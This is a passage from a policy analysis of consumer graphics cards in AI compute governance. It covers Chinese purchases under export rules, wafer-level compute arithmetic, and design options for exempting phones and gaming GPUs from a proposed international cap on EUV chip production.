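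The Financial Times figures are more favorable to IAPS. They imply that factories in China will make up to 2.5 million AI chips in 2026. The cards would equal only a fifth of that output if the average chip had about 0.6 of an H100's TPP. The CNAS calculation implies about 0.76 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the best Chinese chips, and the 2.5 million surely include many weaker ones. The cards therefore probably equal more than a fifth of the output, but the production estimates differ too much to say how much more.

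CNAS calculated that 890,000 H200s would have twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, as announced by December 2025, and nearly as much computing capacity as OpenAI had worldwide. By those figures, a million compliant cards would equal about two-thirds of that data center's capacity or a third of OpenAI's. American computing capacity has grown about threefold a year, so the same cards would be a much smaller fraction of either by the end of 2026.

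### Can consumer cards matter at the frontier?

One argument holds that a stockpile of consumer cards could not do much AI work because buyers can't get enough cards, the cards are too slow when thousands of them train one model, and the US would notice and stop any pool large enough to matter.

The 2026 purchases are the strongest evidence against the claim that there are too few cards. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that leading American training runs use about 100,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, 330,000 compliant cards would match their arithmetic speed, and Chinese companies reportedly bought about a million in a year. But CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether one developer can concentrate enough chips, and the million cards are split among several companies.

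The next purchases may also be small. A source in The Indian Express suggested that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could get only 5 to 10 percent of their RTX Pro 5500 orders. They would then share 150,000 to 300,000 cards, or at most 45,000 to 91,000 H100-equivalents. One source gave 3 million cards as Nvidia's limit for 2027. If Nvidia made that many and sold them all to China, which would require no license, they would add about 910,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 890,000 H200s that CNAS calculated the January 2026 rule would allow.

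The purchases are weak evidence of whether pooled cards are too slow for training, because the buyers wanted them mainly for inference. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described large-scale training on consumer chips as possible, but substantially slower and more expensive. RoundPipe weakens that judgment for a single server, but the judgment still holds for thousands of servers.

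A million RTX 4090s would draw 450 megawatts, almost twice as much as H100s with the same TPP, so hiding them in one place would be very hard. Smaller pools would be harder to police. The paper behind *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that, even if nobody hides anything, enforcement of a pause on AI development probably breaks down at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 33,000 compliant cards, more than the 26,000 needed to match the arithmetic performance of GPT-4's cluster. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that, instead of the cards, inspectors could look for the high-capacity network switches that such a cluster would need.

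Export controls are a different case, because a buyer of compliant cards has no reason to hide them. IAPS called its massive investment scenario implausible because BIS would react. But in November 2026, a month after newspapers reported the million cards, BIS left cards with a TPP below 4,800 out of its remote access rule. The rule's limit for a data center is 12 million TPP, and a million of these cards have up to 400 times that. So far the Chinese government has done more than the US government to keep these cards out of China.

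The three premises also leave out an indirect route. A company that moves its chatbots to consumer cards can use its data-center GPUs for training. A million compliant cards taking over inference, with the 11 percent loss in the example above, could free up to about 270,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of the training runs that CSIS describes. The freed chips would have the fast links and memory that the cards lack.

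Moving inference to consumer Nvidia cards helps with training only if a company has enough data-center chips that are good for training. Many of the data-center chips in China come from Huawei, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had dropped a plan to train its next model on Huawei chips because of unstable performance and poor communication between chips. A company with mostly Huawei chips would be freeing hardware that is hard to train on.

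## Whether consumer chips could be exempted from an EUV cap

A large stock of consumer cards can handle much of a company's inference work, so an EUV cap that ignored gaming cards would leave one source of AI computing free to grow. A cap that counted every chip would also restrict phone and laptop chips, which are nearly useless for large AI workloads. The drafters of a cap must either accept one of these results or write an exemption that avoids both.

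No published plan for an EUV cap appears to exempt consumer chips, so this analysis is new, though it draws on proposals for related limits. The case for an exemption depends on four claims: inspectors can tell consumer chips from AI chips at the point where the cap applies, exempt chips would add little AI capacity, capping them would heavily burden ordinary users, and chipmakers would not move production into the exempt class. The evidence for all four is stronger for phone chips than for gaming GPUs.

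### Published positions on consumer chips

Few researchers have proposed capping chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds production caps in only two. The paper excludes consumer GPUs and CPUs from its analysis and does not settle whether anyone could use them to violate an agreement.

One of the two is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under its Article VI, inspectors would track AI chips from fabrication to installation in a data center. A council that starts with the United States and China could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Member countries could trade other advanced chips freely. This is the closest thing in print to a consumer exemption, but the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written.

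The moratorium that Barnett and colleagues sketch is simpler. It would pause production of new AI computing hardware everywhere, and their description mentions no exception for gaming cards or phones. They think rival states could verify it easily, because each would only need to check that the other's factories were making no new cutting-edge chips. Their separate plan would monitor how people use computing instead of stopping production. Under that plan, they hope to leave consumer computers alone unless capable models have already spread widely or dangerous work comes to need very little computing.

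Baker and colleagues avoid consumer hardware by looking only at uses of thousands of high-end chips. They count 100 high-end gaming cards as equal to 33 H100s, so a rule on the use of a few dozen AI chips would require inspectors to find anyone who secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. They still list the RTX 5090 as an edge case in deciding which chips to monitor.

Aarne and Petrie offer the most direct support for an exemption. They propose equipping AI chips with a tamper-resistant device that could prove to outsiders how the owner was using them. They think governments could probably exempt consumer chips, provided they made reasonable efforts to limit the chips' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one actor from stockpiling them. They argue that intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would notice a large pool of gaming cards, and that a small one would not be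 very dangerous as long as its owner could not get the most powerful models. They also point out that nobody could recall the gaming cards people already own, so restrictions on new cards would do little to stop a small group with bad intentions.

Their argument applies only partly to an EUV cap. Old cards wear out and become outdated, so over ten years new chips matter far more than existing ones. A cap is also meant to limit the world's total AI capacity, including that of large companies that operate openly.

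### Recognizing consumer chips at the scanner

An exemption only makes sense if the cap limits how much the scanners print. A factory can use a scanner for any product, so under a cap on the number of scanners, chips for cheaper phones would compete with AI accelerators for the same machines. The natural unit for the cap is one EUV exposure of one wafer, because newer processes use EUV for more layers and so take more scanner time per wafer.

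Inspectors could then sort chips by design. Each design needs its own set of masks, which a chipmaker could register before production starts. Barnett and colleagues list inspections as one possible tool for ensuring that a factory makes only authorized designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest a stricter rule for the factory that would make their security processor. Its manufacturing equipment would be locked to one design and could print another only with approval from an international representative.

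An exemption would work well for phone processors, which are small, have modest arithmetic capacity and include parts, such as a camera processor, that an AI accelerator doesn't need. Nobody can turn the die into a server GPU after it leaves the factory. An inspector could check the design once, exempt every wafer printed from its masks, and return only to confirm that the masks had not changed.

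Design registration does not settle the harder cases, because the same AD102 masks make dies for gaming, workstation and server cards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what a chip does from its outward characteristics. They compare their production monitoring with a 1987 missile treaty that let inspectors weigh trucks leaving a factory and sometimes X-ray them. A missile was too big to hide in a small truck, but AD102 dies look the same whichever product they are going into.

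Regulators could wait to grant exemptions until the chips are in finished products. Each wafer would count against the chipmaker's allowance when a scanner exposed it, and that allowance would be restored once inspectors confirmed that the dies had gone into exempt products. Tax authorities use a similar system when they refund import duty on goods that a company later exports. For phones, the allowance could be restored automatically. For GPUs, inspectors would have to follow each die through testing, packaging and assembly, as they would already do for AI chips under the draft treaty.

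Refunds would always leave part of a chipmaker's allowance tied up in unfinished goods, because a leading-edge wafer takes months to go through a factory. They would also require inspectors to track millions of gaming cards in addition to the AI chips. Inspectors could quickly identify dies packaged with HBM, which is easy to see, but not server cards that use graphics memory, such as the L40S.

### The arithmetic on one wafer

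Under an EUV cap, the relevant measure is how much AI computing each wafer can provide. An estimate of the number of dies that fit on a wafer is:

N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and the RTX 4090's die of 608.5 square millimeters, N is 116.2 − 27.0, or 89 after rounding down. For the H100's die of 814 square millimeters, it is 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 after rounding down.

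| Chip | Dies per wafer | TPP per chip | TPP per wafer | Share of an H100 wafer | Uses EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 63 | 15,832 | 997,000 | 100% | Yes |
| RTX 5080 | 152 | 3,602 | 548,000 | 55% | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 89 | 5,285 | 470,000 | 47% | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 69 | 6,704 | 463,000 | 46% | Yes |
| A100 | 62 | 4,992 | 310,000 | 31% | No |
| RTX 3090 | 85 | 2,280 | 194,000 | 19% | No |
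| Phone processor (100 mm²) | 640 | 280 | 179,000 | 18% | Yes |

An RTX 4090 has only a third of an H100's TPP, but its smaller die lets the factory fit 41 percent more of them on each wafer, so a wafer of 4090s carries nearly half the TPP of a wafer of H100s. The 89 RTX 4090s from one wafer also have about 43 percent of the combined memory bandwidth of the 63 H100s from another.

Defects narrow the gap between the gaming wafer and the H100 wafer, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, if every defect ruined a die, 54 percent of the RTX 4090 dies and 44 percent of the H100 dies would survive, and the gaming wafer would have 58 percent of the H100 wafer's TPP. In practice Nvidia sells many flawed dies with the faulty blocks switched off, so the true figure is probably between 47 and 58 percent.

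Gaming cards compare less favorably with newer AI chips. A wafer holds about 59 dies of Rubin's maximum size, enough for 29 Rubin GPUs with a combined TPP of about 1.86 million. A wafer of RTX 5090s has a quarter of that TPP. But Rubin reportedly uses a 3-nanometer process, which needs more EUV exposures per wafer, so the gap in TPP per hour of scanner time is smaller.

The phone figure is the most misleading in the table. A wafer of phone processors has 18 percent of an H100 wafer's nominal TPP, but the processors are spread across 640 phones, each with 8 gigabytes of memory and a different owner. TPP per wafer is a good measure of what a design could do in a data center only if somebody would install it in one.

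### How much capacity an exemption would release

Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that the world probably did not have enough consumer GPUs for a dangerous stockpile, and that legal and practical obstacles kept major companies from taking advantage of the cards' low cost. Chinese companies then reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026. These purchases are strong evidence that the practical obstacles are small when better chips are scarce, as they would be everywhere under an EUV cap. No treaty restricted those companies, though, so the purchases are weak evidence about what a company would do if its government had promised not to use consumer cards.

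Consumer cards also weaken limits on clusters. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips without monitoring. They chose that number partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which very few individuals can afford. Measured by TPP, an owner could have 47 RTX 4090s without exceeding that limit, and at launch prices those cost about $75,000. A university department or a small company could easily spend that much.

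The draft also limits a cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. This would cover some consumer machines with very little computing power. The linked Mac Studios that Geerling tested had 1.5 terabytes of memory, so they would need monitoring if inspectors counted unified memory as accelerator memory, even though their GPUs' combined TPP was less than that of one H100.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not stay adequate for long without other restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can train, the limit would have to fall at the same rate, to 5.3 H100-equivalents after a year and 1.8 after two. The time until the limit reaches a single device with h H100-equivalents is:

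t = ln(16 / h) / ln 3

This gives 3.3 years for an RTX 5090 (h = 0.42) and 6.1 years for the slowest Copilot+ laptop (h = 0.02). The calculation ignores memory, which would hold a laptop back for much longer, and the trend may not continue. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

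They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they conclude that governments would have to restrict AI research. If research continues freely, exempt gaming cards become more useful for dangerous work every year, even if Nvidia never improves them. Restricting research would make an exemption that is tolerable when the agreement begins more likely to remain so.

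### AI chips made without EUV

An EUV cap would also miss some good AI chips. TSMC made the A100 on a 7-nanometer process and Samsung made the RTX 3090 on an 8-nanometer process, both using only DUV scanners. An EUV cap in place since 2019 would not have prevented the training of GPT-4, which reportedly ran on A100s.

Under an EUV cap with no exemptions, Nvidia would have to use its allowance to make a $549 RTX 5070 but could make as many A100s as DUV factories could print, because the A100 is made without EUV. That boundary seems odd, since a wafer of A100s has about two-thirds of the TPP of a wafer of RTX 4090s, and the A100's HBM and NVLink make it much better than a gaming card for large training jobs.

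This matters mainly in China today. Huawei's Ascend 910C is a 7-nanometer-generation chip with more than twice the TPP of an RTX 4090. The American Enterprise Institute describes Chinese purchases of DUV immersion tools as a critical gap in the 2022 US equipment controls. CNAS is more worried about older equipment that "can still produce advanced AI chips at scale" than about China's prototype EUV scanner, which reportedly won't be commercially viable before 2030.

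DUV production is still a poor substitute for EUV. It takes 3.2 wafers of A100s to match the TPP of one wafer of H100s, and each A100 wafer needs extra exposures for its finest layers. The finished chips also use more electricity for the same work. But an AI company facing a tight EUV cap might pay for the extra wafers, exposures and electricity.

Extending the cap to DUV scanners would close the gap, but it would also make exemptions far more important, since those machines print chips for cars, factory equipment and household appliances. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers more than EUV. It defines "advanced computer chips" as anything made at 28 nanometers or below and treats AI chips as a subset. Under that definition, a treaty body could count an A100 and ignore a phone chip, but only because the draft limits finished AI chips, whatever scanner made them.

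### The cost to ordinary users

The best argument for treating consumer chips separately is that a wafer of them sells for far less than a wafer of AI chips. At $30,000 each, the 63 H100s from one wafer sell for about $1.9 million. At the launch price of $1,599, the 89 RTX 4090s from one wafer sell for about $142,000. These retail prices include memory and other parts, but a 13-fold gap is too large for those costs to explain.

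If a cap forced all products to compete for the same allowance, AI companies could outbid almost everyone else, and gaming cards would disappear long before AI accelerators became scarce. Nvidia's reported plan to shift TSMC capacity from workstation cards to Rubin suggests that AI chips have already begun to displace other products without a cap.

Makers of expensive phones could compete better for wafers under a cap than makers of cheap ones. One wafer yields 640 phone processors, enough for $640,000 worth of phones at $1,000 each but only $128,000 worth at $200 each. The maker of a $1,000 phone could pay far more for the processor without raising the phone's price much, so a cap with no exemption would fall hardest on people who buy cheap devices with EUV-made chips.

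Exempting phones from an EUV cap would be both valuable and risky because so many phones are made. If half a billion phones a year used a 100-square-millimeter processor made with EUV, the processors would take up about 780,000 wafers before defects. The same number of wafers would hold 49 million H100 dies. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so a cap tight enough to stop that total from growing would, without an exemption, leave phones with a small part of the scanner time they use now.

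Ordinary users would still have alternatives. Existing phones, laptops and consoles would keep working, and manufacturers could go back to processes that need no EUV, which they used for the processor in every phone sold before 2019. The RTX 3090 is still a good gaming card, though its TPP is only a third of the RTX 5090's. New devices would be slower or have shorter battery life, and people could probably live with that for gaming. Doing the same to every new phone and laptop would be far more harmful to users, and it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to it.

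An exemption for processors would not be enough, because the large memory makers also use EUV for a few layers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that if China's two main memory makers suddenly lost access to ASML's tools or servicing, prices would come under more pressure for consumer devices and servers. The report expects the current memory shortage to last well into the 2030s. Its warning is about a different restriction, since those two companies rely on older ASML equipment, but it shows how quickly a limit on lithography could affect people who have never bought an AI chip. A cap would have to exempt ordinary memory but count HBM, which inspectors can recognize because its dies are designed differently.

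### Whether production would move into the exempt class

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the export rules, and an exemption from an EUV cap would give it a much larger reward for doing so. The RTX Pro 5500 shows the size of the incentive. Its core count suggests that it uses the same die as the RTX 5090, and a wafer holds about 69 of those dies. They sell for about $787,000 as RTX Pro 5500s at the reported price of $11,400 each, compared with $138,000 as RTX 5090s at the launch price.

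Suppose an EUV cap removes the scanner time for 100 wafers of H100s but exempts gaming cards. Chipmakers could use that time to print 100 wafers of RTX 4090s, which have as much TPP as 47 wafers of H100s. The cap would then reduce the world's new AI compute by 53 H100 wafers' worth, a little more than half of what its designers intended. With RTX 5080s, the reduction would be only 45 wafers' worth. If the cap removed 100 wafers of Rubin chips instead, the reduction would be about 75 Rubin wafers' worth, because the gap between the best AI chips and gaming cards has widened.

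These figures depend on gaming dies staying as they are. A company that knew its gaming cards were exempt could give the next die more tensor cores and fewer graphics circuits, stop halving the speed of its more exact 16-bit mode, and put 48 or 96 gigabytes of memory on each card. The card would still run games, so the company could honestly sell it as a gaming card. The gap in TPP per wafer would then shrink with each generation.

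Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for strict numerical limits. The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but let each navy build as many cruisers as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons. The major navies responded by building cruisers close to that weight, and in 1930 they had to negotiate a second treaty that limited cruisers too. An unlimited exemption for gaming cards would similarly invite chipmakers to build many cards that only just qualify.

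Phones are much less likely to attract production in this way. No AI company wants a million phone processors, and a larger phone chip with more arithmetic capacity would cost more and drain the battery faster. Computers with large unified memory are a more plausible route, because a company could legitimately sell a desktop chip with fast memory and high arithmetic capacity, and also sell thousands of them to a data center.

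### Comparing the designs

Someone who wants to cap EUV production has at least five ways to deal with consumer chips.

| Design | What inspectors check | AI computing that could escape | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Total EUV output | Only chips made without EUV | Severe for phones, PCs and games |
| Exempt chips under 4,800 TPP | Speed of each finished chip | Any number of cards like the RTX 5080 | Flagship gaming cards become scarce |
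| Exempt chips under 1,600 TPP | Speed of each finished chip | Little today | Most new gaming cards and some consoles become scarce |
| Exempt locked or tracked products | Locks, links and sales records | Whatever buyers unlock or resell | Less freedom to modify hardware |
| Separate consumer quota | Output of each group | At most the whole gaming quota | Supply cannot grow freely |

A cap with no exemption for consumer chips would be the easiest to verify. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to a verified shutdown of chip factories, but they judge that inspecting what a working factory makes would take significant effort. They give their lowest rating to monitoring or restricting consumer computing, for which not even a working prototype exists. Governments might accept a complete halt for a short emergency, but over several years the harm to the phone and PC markets would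 probably lead them to end it.

A TPP threshold of 4,800 would count the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 toward the cap and exempt nearly every other consumer chip. The exempt chips would include the RTX 5080, which provides more TPP per wafer than the 4090 or the 5090. A per-chip limit works poorly when wafers are the scarce resource, because chipmakers would make smaller dies and operators would use more cards to do the same work.

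A line at 1,600 is better. It would exempt phones and ordinary laptops and still count even the RTX 5070, the PlayStation 5 Pro, the DGX Spark and probably the M5 Ultra. But the fastest laptop processors are already close to that number, the kind of trend Sastry and colleagues warned about. If regulators raise the line as laptops improve, they will exempt more useful AI hardware, when they should be lowering the line if algorithms keep improving.

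Restricting what gaming cards can do could reduce the risk of exempting them. Aarne and Petrie suggest encouraging manufacturers to sell consumer chips that run only a limited range of software, as game consoles do. A small tax on chips that run any software or have very fast network links could encourage this. A gaming GPU would be harder to lock than a console because its owners expect to run their own programs, and hobbyists have defeated console locks and Nvidia's mining limiter. Limiting the speed of network links would hinder training far more than inference.

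Sales checks avoid the need for a perfect lock. Aarne and Petrie propose asking distributors for documents that show a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. If inspectors check a fraction p of all sales, the chance that they catch at least one of n diverted cards is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors check one sale in a thousand, a buyer who collects 47 RTX 4090s has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in the sample, while one who collects 3,000, enough to match about 1,000 H100s, has a 95 percent chance. The method therefore suits a rule that applies to thousands of AI chips, like the one Baker and colleagues have in mind, but it is almost useless against a cluster just below the draft treaty's limit. It also assumes that inspectors can recognize a false buyer. If a smuggler paid 3,000 people to buy one card each, the buyers would look like gamers unless inspectors asked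 to see the cards again later, which requires a record of serial numbers.

A separate quota would allow some gaming cards to be used for AI but limit the total. Regulators could, for example, allow 20,000 wafers a year for large gaming dies. If all of these wafers were used for RTX 4090s, they would yield about 1.8 million cards before defects, with the same combined TPP as 590,000 H100s. Regulators could assume the worst case, in which all the cards go to AI companies, and subtract that TPP from the AI allowance in advance. No other way of exempting gaming cards gives the cap as firm an upper bound.

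The quota would work better if it were measured in TPP rather than wafers. A wafer quota would give Nvidia a reason to put as much AI computing power as possible on each wafer. Under a TPP quota, a faster gaming die would use up more of the quota, so Nvidia could make more dies by leaving out arithmetic hardware that games don't need. Regulators would have to count the silicon's full speed, including any that Nvidia had switched off, because the company could otherwise report a low figure and restore the rest later. They would also need to account for memory bandwidth in some way, because TPP understates how useful a card is for inference.

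Phones and ordinary laptops don't need a quota. Regulators could exempt their chips design by design, using registered masks and a low TPP threshold, and keep the quota for GPUs and the processors in large-memory desktops. Inspectors would check a few designs to cover most consumer devices, and do the harder work of tracking individual dies for perhaps a dozen designs, where the AI capacity is.

A quota would be hard to negotiate. If regulators divided it by past sales, Nvidia would get most of it and new companies would struggle to enter the market. China would want a share for its own graphics chip makers, which could not get EUV scanners before the cap and so would have no past EUV production to count. Game developers and card makers would press for a larger quota every year, and AI companies would also want one.

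Some proposals restrict who may buy scanners, which avoids the need to classify chips. van Gerven writes that the Dutch proposal by Maheshwari and Barten is mainly aimed at Elon Musk and his planned chip venture, Terafab. Refusing to sell scanners to one company requires no judgment about its products, but it does not help with a foundry that serves everyone. TSMC prints phone processors, gaming cards and most of the world's AI accelerators, so a rule about buyers would have to allow or block all of these chips together.
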